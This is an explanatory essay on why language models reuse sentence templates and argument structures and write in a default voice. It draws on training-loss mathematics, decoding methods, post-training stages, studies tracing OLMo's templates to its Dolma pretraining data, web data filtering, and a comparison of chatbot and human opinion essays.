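# Why language models reuse stock forms of argument and write in a recognisable default voice

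## How language models learn to write

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People who read a lot of chatbot prose tend to recognise it, because it repeats the same sentence structures across unrelated topics, uses the same plan for essays on different questions, and has a brisk, obliging tone in nearly all cases. Explaining these habits requires knowing how developers train the models, because the training text, the example answers and the raters' judgements affect a model at different stages and in different ways.

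### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a very large body of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model slightly so that it gives a higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

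Guessing the next token sounds too local a task to account for the plan of an essay. But the chain rule of probability splits the probability of any text, however long, into next-token steps. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes it for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of "I really like chocolate" is the probability that the first word is "I", times the probability that "really" comes after "I", times the probability that "like" comes after "I really", and so on to the end. The same calculation works for a long essay. If three paragraphs have praised remote work, one of the probabilities being multiplied is the chance that the fourth begins with "However". A model therefore has to learn habits of argument as well as grammar to predict well.

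Training reduces the cross-entropy loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with a model that is given "I really like" and should predict "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the overall loss is the average across all tokens. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Researchers often report the exponential of the average, which they call perplexity.

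This loss has a property that matters for everything about style. Take the opening "The food was", an example from *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020), and suppose (the numbers are invented) that in the training text the next word is "delicious" 60% of the time, "expensive" 30% and "bland" 10%. Three possible predictions then earn these losses:

| Prediction | delicious | expensive | bland | Average loss |
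|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Bets on the favourite | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
| Splits evenly | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

Betting heavily on the commonest word does worst of all, because the 40% of cases where another word follows become very expensive. In general, if $p$ is the true distribution of next words in some context and $q$ is the model's prediction, the loss equals

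$$H(p,q)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the gap between prediction and text, and it reaches zero only when the two are identical. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes that the model's probabilities therefore come to reflect the frequencies in its training data. The relevant frequencies depend on the context, so the model's predictions follow those of leases after the first clauses of a lease and those of angry forum posts after a few lines of one.

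Real models fall short of this ideal, which *A Mathematical Exploration* attributes to imperfect optimisation, finite data and the limits of what a given network can express. Small errors may also matter more in long texts than one would expect from the loss. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) mixes a small share of random noise into a nearly perfect model and derives a bound under which a low cross-entropy gives little control over long outputs. This bound describes a worst case and doesn't establish how far any actual model drifts.

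### Producing text one token at a time

To generate text, a program runs the model on the prompt, gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the program picked tokens at random in exact proportion to their probabilities, text from a perfect model would use each phrase as often as human writing does. But developers usually adjust the probabilities before the program picks.

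Temperature, written $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same. At $T=0.5$, "delicious" in the example above rises from 60% to 78% and "bland" falls from 10% to 2%. At $T=2$, "delicious" falls to 47% and "bland" rises to 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

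Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, excludes the least likely tokens. The program keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$ and samples only from those. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps "delicious" and "expensive", drops "bland", and rescales the remaining probabilities to 67% and 33%.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed top-p sampling after finding problems with both beam search and sampling from a model's unaltered probabilities. They gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. They traced this to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable.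 Sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". The gibberish came from tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, each given slightly too much probability, which together are chosen often enough to make the text incoherent.

Human prose falls between the two and is less probable, token for token, than the text found by searching for the most likely output. Decoding is therefore an obvious first possible cause of stock phrasing to consider, because a low temperature or a tight threshold favours whatever is already common.

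### From base model to chatbot

A base model continues the text it is given rather than answering it. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training is everything developers do to get from the first behaviour to the second, and a tuned model is one that has been through it.

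With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions for every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. For the model with 32 billion parameters, these three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training, and post-training took only nine. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. This complicates later comparisons, because the Olmo 3 base model has already seen some chatbot-like text before post-training begins.

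Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good answers, and train the model to predict the answers with the same next-token loss as before. Special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's. The model still learns to match the frequencies in its training text, but that text is now far smaller and more uniform. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, called for about 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3 later used about a million, mostly from other models such as GPT-4o. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it can pass the first model's habits directly to the second.

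Preference training comes second. In the original version, raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Both methods have a different target from pretraining. Cross-entropy depends on how often people write something, whereas a comparison records only which of two answers somebody liked better. An answer in a rare style can win every comparison, and then only a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, common in such training, stops the chatbot from losing the other styles.

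Lambert describes this second stage as largely about style, and prints two explanations of reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. They come from two versions of a Tülu 3 model with 70 billion parameters, one with supervised fine-tuning only and one with preference training added. The first version writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The second uses numbered points with bold labels, followed by lists of applications and challenges. One pair of answers to one prompt can illustrate the change but not measure it. The first answer also contains a stock formula, as it closes by conceding several challenges and then finding the results promising "despite these challenges".

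The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a fixed rule replaces the reward model. The rule might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, in which case the surrounding prose doesn't affect the reward. Tülu 3 used only about 10,000 prompts in this stage, but developers have since put much more computing power into it, and recipes have grown more varied. Lambert reports that for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, all recent large models, developers trained several specialist models and then trained one final model to imitate them, which is again distillation, but within a single company.

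Researchers disagree about how much of a chatbot comes from each stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the many methods of modern AI as mostly "harnessing" what a predictor has learned from a very large corpus. A stronger view, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", is that nearly all knowledge and ability come from pretraining and that later training only picks a format. Lambert rejects it because base models can gain a good deal of reasoning ability from reinforcement learning. The disagreement about style is narrower, since Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn, among other things, to act as helpful assistants.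 Progress in pretraining therefore does not show what voice a model will end up with.

### Templates and the default voice

A template is a pattern that recurs across texts with different content. To detect templates, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replace each token in a collection of texts with a label, in this case its part of speech. They count any sequence of four to eight labels as a template if it appears at least a set number of times. For example, "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share only the word "a", but both follow the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

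Nothing in the idea limits it to parts of speech. With coarser labels it covers larger units, and three sizes are useful (the examples are invented):

- A sentence frame is a fixed shape with open slots. "From pottery to jazz, the festival has something for everyone" and "From tax law to gardening, the library has something for everyone" fill one frame.
- A paragraph role is a job that a paragraph does at a set place in the text. An essay for cycle lanes and an essay against homework might each have a second-to-last paragraph that starts with "Of course" and grants the other side one modest point.
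- A whole-argument template fixes the order of the steps. Essays on zoos, school uniforms and the four-day week might all define the issue, list benefits, list drawbacks and conclude that the answer lies in balance.

The default voice is the style a tuned model uses when the prompt does not ask for another. A chatbot asked how to keep basil alive might write in its default voice, "Great question! Basil thrives with a little care. Here are some key tips." If the user asks for a tired gardener's answer, the same model may write, "Water it when it droops. Stop moving the pot." A default voice may contain many templates, but it also includes tone, layout and recurring word choices.

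Shaib and colleagues used this definition to test the suspicion about decoding. They had OLMo-7B Instruct, an earlier chatbot from the Allen Institute, summarise film reviews under ten decoding settings: greedy, the default, and temperatures and top-p thresholds from 0.8 to 0.95. The share of summaries with at least one six-token template stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. The share varied more when the model wrote freely with no task, from 71% to 77% under sampling to 100% under greedy decoding. None of the temperatures they list went above 1, so the test does not show what a much flatter distribution would do. But within the ordinary range the settings made almost no difference to the summaries, so the templates must come mostly from the probabilities themselves.

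Templates are easy to confuse with copying, where a model reproduces a passage from its training text word for word. Researchers can look for copying by searching the training text for the same passage, but that search won't find a pattern reused with different words. For example, when OLMo called the film *The Last Black Man in San Francisco* "a poignant, beautifully shot film", the text it generated was new, although nearly all the part-of-speech sequences that recurred across its summaries also occur in its pretraining data.

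Researchers use "loss of diversity" or "mode collapse" to describe a model giving similar answers each time it gets the same prompt. Suppose a model is asked a hundred times to name a café and answers "The Copper Kettle" eighty times. It has lost diversity, even if it didn't copy the name or present it in a stock sentence. Conversely, a model could take a different side of a question in every essay and still give each essay the same structure.

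### Why a single voice needs explaining

A base model that matched human writing perfectly would have no voice of its own. It would continue the opening of a lease in the style of a lease, and with no opening it would write in a different voice each time. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares such a model to an author who can write a vast range of characters, and describes post-training as refining one of them, "the Assistant". This character still shows traces of its human origins. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it does not explain why the Assistant has its particular prose style.

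A model's voice may be partly selected before post-training. Developers can get a rudimentary assistant from a base model by writing the prompt as a dialogue with a helpful assistant. This format by itself narrows the range of voices, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply.

People also use stock forms of argument, and a model that matched human writing perfectly would use them as often as people do in the same kind of text. A rate well above this human baseline needs explaining, and so does a single default voice in a model trained on text with millions of voices. The example answers used in training might come from too few people, or from another model. Raters might also prefer familiar writing, and preference training might turn a slight preference into something the model does almost every time. These explanations predict changes at different stages of training,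 so researchers can begin to separate them by comparing one model's writing before and after each stage.

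## Sentence patterns traced to OLMo's training text

To test whether a habit of phrasing comes from pretraining, researchers need to see the pretraining text, which most AI companies keep private. But the Allen Institute for AI published Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection behind its early OLMo models, and released versions of the model from different points in training. Shaib and colleagues used both to make the first direct link between a chatbot's sentence patterns and a known training set.

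### The search through Dolma

The templates were the 100 most common part-of-speech sequences in 500 summaries of film reviews by OLMo-7B Instruct. One template is verb, article, adjective, conjunction, adjective, noun, as in "creates a unique and intense viewing", from the summary for *The Last Black Man in San Francisco*. It appeared in 103 of the 500 summaries. The film-review example has 35 different repeated sequences, and 33 of them occur in Dolma, OLMo's training text.

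For the main test, they labelled a random 10 billion tokens of Dolma in the same way and listed the 50,000 most common six-label sequences. They counted a template as present in the pretraining data if it was on this list. About 75% of OLMo's templates were on it, compared with 34% of randomly chosen six-label sequences that were not templates. The templates also ranked far higher, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the other sequences.

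The abstract gives nearly the same figures, 76% and 35%, but says the comparison is with "human-authored text". If only 35% of people's templates were on the list, OLMo's sentence patterns would be much more ordinary than people's. The results section supports a weaker claim, because it compares sequences that recur in OLMo's output with sequences that don't. Almost any English writer's work would show a gap in that comparison, since a pattern that is common in one large collection of prose is usually common in another. A comparison with people would require extracting templates from human summaries and looking those up in the same list. The results show that most of OLMo's templates are among the most common patterns in its pretraining text, but they do not show whether people's templates are any rarer.

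The timing is separate evidence that these patterns come from the training text. Shaib and colleagues measured the perplexity of text that fits the templates under successive versions of OLMo. In the first version, after 4 billion tokens (little more than a thousandth of Dolma), the average was already down to about 200, compared with about 500 for random six-token sequences, and it stayed below the average for random sequences for the rest of pretraining. Fine-tuning had not started, so neither example answers nor raters can have introduced the patterns.

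Post-training can still change how often a model uses these patterns, or add others. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds that post-training moves output away from the style of human text. Researchers can also trace some output to this stage. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), open models prompted with chat-format markers produced text resembling their post-training examples. None of this tracing is a controlled experiment, which would require removing a pattern from Dolma and retraining the model.

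Shaib and colleagues also tested whether OLMo repeats specific training passages with the same sentence pattern but different words. They gave it 50 tokens from passages that occur very often in Dolma and compared its continuations with the originals. About 5.3% matched word for word, and 6.4% matched when only the parts of speech had to agree, so even with such common passages the looser test added only about one percentage point. In one case the original text was "shy, redundant and may veer into the quartiers of irritation", and OLMo produced "timid, recursive, and could veer into the quarters of annoyance". In another, it kept a sentence about industrial rents but changed the prices. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use because most prompts don't come from passages this common.

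### OLMo's summaries and people's

Shaib and colleagues compared the models' summaries with human ones in three genres to test whether the models overuse templates, because finding a template in the training data doesn't show that they do. The medical texts are Cochrane reviews, which sum up the evidence on a treatment.

| Genre and writer | Average length in words | Summaries with a six-label template | Templates per word |
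|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, people | 25 | 46.4% | 0.040 |
| Film reviews, OLMo-7B | 194 | 97.0% | 0.041 |
| News, people | 58 | 36.0% | 0.013 |
| News, OLMo-7B | 177 | 91.2% | 0.025 |
| Medical reviews, people | 74 | 83.3% | 0.049 |
| Medical reviews, OLMo-7B | 158 | 74.0% | 0.030 |

The third column exaggerates the gap between OLMo and people on films and news, because a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, OLMo's film summaries contain templates at almost exactly the human rate, and its news summaries at about twice the human rate. Its medical summaries have a lower rate than the human ones, probably because Cochrane's writers follow guidelines for writing summaries. Other models had higher rates than OLMo. On films, for example, Llama-3-70B produced 0.151 templates per word, nearly four times the human rate.

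OLMo's film summaries still look repetitive by a different measure. Compression software shrinks a file more when the file contains more repeated sequences. The software shrank the part-of-speech labels of OLMo's summaries by a factor of 6.45, those of the human summaries by 5.31, and those of the original reviews by 5.82. The original reviews are much longer than OLMo's summaries, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

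Asking OLMo to be creative made little difference. When the prompt changed from "Write a short summary" to "Write a short summary and be creative", the share of its film summaries containing a template fell from 97.0% to 96.2%. Decoding settings also had little effect (see the previous section). Larger models did not reliably use fewer templates. Among the Llama-2 models, the number of templates per word in film summaries rose with size, from 0.047 to 0.123.

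Later work on conversation also suggests that models draw on a common stock of structures. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) had sixteen models write the next turn in human conversations. The models' replies shared more grammatical structure with the previous turn than people's replies did. To test whether the models were simply using structures that overlap with almost anything, the study also compared each reply with a turn from an unrelated conversation. Beyond that baseline, the models reused the previous turn's structures no more than people did. The extra overlap therefore seems to come more from frequent use of common grammar than from imitation of the other speaker.

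### Why common patterns come first

The training loss is an average over every token in the corpus, so a pattern affects it in proportion to how often the pattern occurs. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a sentence frame appears in one document in a hundred and an obscure fact in one in a million. If learning either would reduce the loss by the same amount per occurrence, learning the frame lowers the average ten thousand times as much. Training therefore adjusts the model correspondingly more for the frame, and those adjustments come from documents on every subject.

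Common words account for most of the loss even in well-trained models. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) studies OLMo-2, the successor to OLMo, and attributes 71% of the loss in the 1-billion-parameter model and 72.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model to 2,500 frequent words. A model can therefore lower its loss considerably by predicting more accurately where words like "a", "and" or "but" go.

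Several studies have observed the resulting order of learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures when a model learns each token and finds that it learns rare tokens substantially later than frequent ones. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), the loss first falls for data of all frequencies, which the paper interprets as the model learning syntax. The loss then falls fastest for common material, and rarer knowledge follows. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with simple statistics, such as the frequency of words and short word sequences. Three kinds of network went through the same phases, which suggests that the prediction task itself sets the order. However, two of the three were small models, and the sequences had at most five words.

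This explains why OLMo had learned templates after 4 billion tokens, but not why models overuse them. A model that learned a template first and everything else later would still use it only as often as its training text does.

### How an opening settles the type of text

Sentence frames are short, and an essay's plan is long. To get from one to the other, it helps to think of the training text as a mixture of document types. A short prompt such as "Should cities ban cars?" could begin a newspaper column, a forum thread or a memoir. If $c$ is the prompt, $x$ the text that follows and $k$ the type of document, an accurate prediction is a weighted average over the types:

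$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_k P(k\mid c)\,P(x\mid k,c).$$

Once the model has produced a first sentence, that sentence becomes part of the context for everything after it. It is evidence about the type, and Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$P(k\mid x,c)=\frac{P(k\mid c)\,P(x\mid k,c)}{\sum_j P(j\mid c)\,P(x\mid j,c)}.$$

In an invented example, the prompt allows three types, and the model happens to produce a balanced opening, such as "There are good arguments on both sides."

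| Type of text | Weight before | Chance of a balanced opening | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion column | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.85 |
| Forum reply | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| Personal story | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.117, and dividing each by that total gives the table's last column. After one sentence, the probability that the text is a newspaper column has risen from an even chance to very likely. If a second sentence is just as typical of newspaper columns, that probability rises to 0.96. From then on the model is in effect predicting what columnists write next, including the concession near the end. The arithmetic describes what accurate prediction amounts to, so it holds even if the network doesn't contain three labelled types.

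The account explains why a single text keeps to one plan, but not why a hundred texts should all have the same plan. Suppose another attempt begins "I was nineteen when I sold my car", an opening with a probability of 0.01 in a column, 0.02 in a forum reply and 0.30 in a personal story. The weight of the personal story then rises from 0.2 to 0.85. Averaged over all possible openings, the weights are still exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so sampling from the unaltered probabilities preserves the variety of the mixture, and something else must reduce it. If a program always chose the most likely opening, and that was the balanced one at 11.7%, every answer would start as a probable column. A chat format or fine-tuning can also reduce the variety by changing the starting weights.

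The account also assumes that a sentence's shape carries information about what kind of text it belongs to, and there is experimental evidence that models use such information. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own part-of-speech pattern. For countries, one sentence was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The largest model completed the pair correctly 94% of the time when a familiar pattern appeared with its usual kind of fact, but only 40% of the time when the pattern came from another kind of fact. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites but kept the pattern, accuracy was still 93%, which suggests that the model relied partly on the pattern where it should have relied on meaning. Random words in the same pattern reduced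 accuracy to 13%, so grammar alone was not enough. The researchers built the link between pattern and subject into the data, and the link is looser in ordinary web text. The experiment also tested subjects rather than document types, but models could use the same kind of cue for both.

### Does next-token training narrow the output?

The mixture argument assumes a perfect model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested imperfect ones, using artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew exactly. They measure variety by the chance that two independent draws from a distribution coincide, which is the sum of the squared probabilities:

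$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2.$$

In the previous section's example, the true $C$ for the word after "The food was" is 0.46. The prediction that gave "delicious" 90% has a $C$ of about 0.82, and the even split has 0.33. The ratio $R$ is the model's $C$ divided by the true $C$, which is 1.78 for the first prediction and 0.72 for the second. The model repeats itself too much when $R$ is above 1 and is too varied when $R$ is below 1. At $R=2$, it has half as many effective choices as the language it learned from.

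Averaged over many training runs, the departure from 1 splits into three parts. If $b$ is the difference between the average model's probabilities and the true ones,

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-1=\frac{1}{C(p)}\Big[\text{variance between runs}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b\Big].$$

The first two parts can only narrow the output. Variance does so even when the models are right on average. Suppose a coin is fair, one model gives heads a probability of 90%, and another gives it 10%. Their average is correct, but each model repeats itself more than the coin does, with an $R$ of 1.64. The last part can be positive or negative. It is negative when the average model gives too little probability to the common tokens, and it can then outweigh the other two.

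The first language had 1,024 tokens, and each token depended on the 16 before it. Skobelev and colleagues trained small GPTs, which share the general design of large chatbots, starting from random settings. They trained 10,000 models, 100 at each of 100 sample sizes ranging from 32,000 to a million sequences. With the least data, the models were too varied because they had not moved far enough from their random start. For most sample sizes, they were too narrow.

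For a second language, with a vocabulary of 50,000, they first trained the models to favour the 32 most common tokens. This imitates a model that already has strong habits from similar text. After fine-tuning on only 500 sequences, $R$ was about 4.5. In both languages, more data brought the models' variety closer to the true level.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that this must happen as the model approaches the true distribution:

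$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

The right-hand side is the square root of the avoidable part of the loss. As training reduces the avoidable loss to zero, the model's variety has to match that of its data. The guarantee is weak for long texts, because the avoidable loss adds up over tokens and the bound rules nothing out once the total reaches 1. A 500-token essay reaches that total with an average avoidable loss of 0.002 per token. In the check on the first language, the smallest gap in any context was 0.035.

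So next-token training does not inherently make a model's output narrow, but training on too little data often does. In the same paper's test with real language, Qwen3.5-2B, a small chatbot from Alibaba, answered questions from a large American social survey with about as much variety as the respondents. Fine-tuning it on a small set of human answers raised its $R$ to 2.22, and using much more of the same data brought it back to about 1. The survey answers were multiple-choice and the artificial languages have no paragraphs, so neither experiment tests how models organise an essay. But models are pretrained on trillions of tokens, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain their overuse of common sentence frames.

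### What the web text contains

A well-trained model matches its training text, and that text is not a fair sample of human writing. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned web pages into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate a large model's labels. It then measures how two widely used quality filters change the proportion of each format. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a language model would rate as educational. The DCLM filter keeps pages whose wording resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

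| Format | Cleaned web text | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
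| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

FineWeb-Edu quadruples the share of encyclopedia-like articles and nearly eliminates user reviews. The DCLM filter changes the mix of formats less, keeping more comments and fiction, but it also selects heavily within each format. Wettig and colleagues tested this by choosing pages at random while matching each filter's mix of topics and formats. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35% of DCLM's. Much of the DCLM filter's effect therefore comes from which blog posts or comments it keeps, and it favours those that resemble a chatbot's conversations. A model trained on the filtered text may pick up some of a chatbot's manner before post-training begins.

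Other filters define good prose differently. According to *Data Caricatures* (2025), the filter for Google's PaLM model learned to tell Wikipedia, books and the OpenWebText collection from ordinary web pages. Some developers judge pages by a language model's perplexity. *propella-1* (2026) warns that this method favours Wikipedia-like text, penalises conversation and gives fluent nonsense good scores. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops it if any score is too low, which cut a collection of 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A vivid but rambling story could easily fail this test.

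Lightly filtered web text still contains a lot of argued prose. In one English collection, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, report 416 billion tokens of opinion writing (including reviews and sermons), 314 billion of discussion forums and 32 billion of transcribed speech. They also trained small models on one kind of text at a time. The model trained on opinion writing ranked fourth on standard benchmarks, well ahead of those trained on forums and speech. A developer who chooses data by benchmark score therefore has a reason to keep opinion writing and drop forums and speech, which would raise the column's starting weight in the mixture example.

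How much this affects a chatbot's style is still unclear, because these studies measured knowledge and reasoning rather than prose. Newer web crawls also contain chatbots' own writing, which makes the human share harder to judge. Developers may be able to filter less, since *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to the low-quality text removed by a standard set of cleaning rules, which leaves only 13% of the raw tokens.

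## Opinion essays by five models and by human writers

The templates in OLMo's summaries were six words long. To find out whether models also repeat whole arguments, researchers need many people and several models to answer the same question. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) took human essays from two publications that ask several writers to respond to one topic. They compared these with essays by five chatbots, looking at the main claim, supporting reasons and paragraph order.

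### The debates and the prompts

Room for Debate was a *New York Times* web feature, closed in 2018, in which invited writers each answered a question in a short essay. Kim and colleagues used 195 of these debates, with 1,039 essays and a median length of 352 words. They added 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, where writers reply to a lead essay. The 448 replies had a median length of 1,150 words. They left out debates whose natural answer changes within about a year, because the models know about later events.

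The chatbots were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They produced 23,381 essays under three conditions:

- Question only: the model got the debate question and wrote one essay per request, several times over.
- Diverse set: the model wrote as many essays as the debate had human writers, all in one request, with instructions to vary the position, the reasons and the order of the argument as much as possible.
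- Assigned position: the model got one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote as that person.

Every prompt also included instructions to engage directly with the issue and rely on evidence and reasoning. These instructions may encourage an early thesis and discourage a long anecdote. The human writers had instructions from their own editors, which may have differed.

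### Matching arguments and counting the unique ones

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, summed up each essay's main argument in a sentence and listed its supporting arguments, usually four or five. It then compared arguments from the same debate in pairs and labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. For example, two essays on seafood matched because both argued that people should eat species lower in the food chain, although only one also called for regulation. Two essays on veganism did not match, because one argued that a well-planned vegan diet is healthy for most people and the other that it can't suit everyone.

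Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand as a check, marking whether each pair matched. They agreed with each other on 90% of the pairs, and Gemini agreed with each of them on 93%.

The unique rate is the share of arguments in a group that match no other argument in it. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculate the rate for samples of equal size. If a group has $n$ arguments and argument $i$ matches $d_i$ of the others, the rate for samples of $m$ arguments is

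$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{n-d_i-k}{n-k}.$$

The product is the chance that argument $i$ has no match among $m-1$ others drawn at random. In an invented example, nine people write essays, two of them make the same argument, and each sample contains five of the nine arguments. The other seven arguments are unique in every sample that includes them. Each of the two matching arguments is unique in only half of the samples that include it, those that leave out the other. The rate is therefore $(7+2\times 0.5)/9$, or 89%. The rate is zero for five models that all make the same argument.

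### Five models with one favourite answer

One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility that marketing encourages. Two of the nine human writers took a similar view. Another human writer described religious purification as a search for the sacred, and another wrote that grace comes from accepting life's messiness. None of the models' representative answers resembled either of these.

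In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In *Boston Review* the rates were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. In the *New York Times* debates, 77% of the models' main arguments matched at least one human argument.

Each model wrote several essays on each question, but Kim and colleagues picked one representative argument per model before calculating the 3.4% rate. They therefore compared the typical answers of five models with the individual answers of several people. If a model argued for moderation in four essays and for something else in a fifth, the fifth would probably not count. The rate shows that the typical answers of models from five companies are nearly the same, but not how much a single model's answers vary between attempts. The human essays may also be more varied than usual,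 because editors who commission a debate have a reason to choose writers who disagree.

The models' positions were also milder. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays strongly supported or opposed the proposition, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. But some of the hedging comes from the questions. The question in one debate was what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, which almost requires a balanced answer. All five models named better government services as the gain and weaker democratic accountability as the loss. The summaries of their arguments all begin with "While", but Gemini 3 Flash wrote those summaries, so the word may come from it and not from the essays.

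Most of the human essays are much older than the models, and some are probably in the training data. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the six most recent *Boston Review* forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026. The human rate was 84.0% and the models' rate was 35.6%. All six forums appeared after the training cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only one appeared after those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the other two developers don't disclose a cutoff. The check therefore reliably excludes training data only for Gemini. Still, memorisation would not obviously explain the models' narrow range, because a model that had memorised a debate could use all of its arguments.

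### Asking for a wider range

Asking for a diverse set of essays raised the unique rate considerably. Within each model's own set, the rate was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini. Several models were close to the human rate, and Gemini was above it.

However, many of the new arguments differed from the human ones. A typical model covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments in the *New York Times* debates. All five models together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by only one. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, for example, one of the four human writers proposed raising the entrance fee, but no model did.

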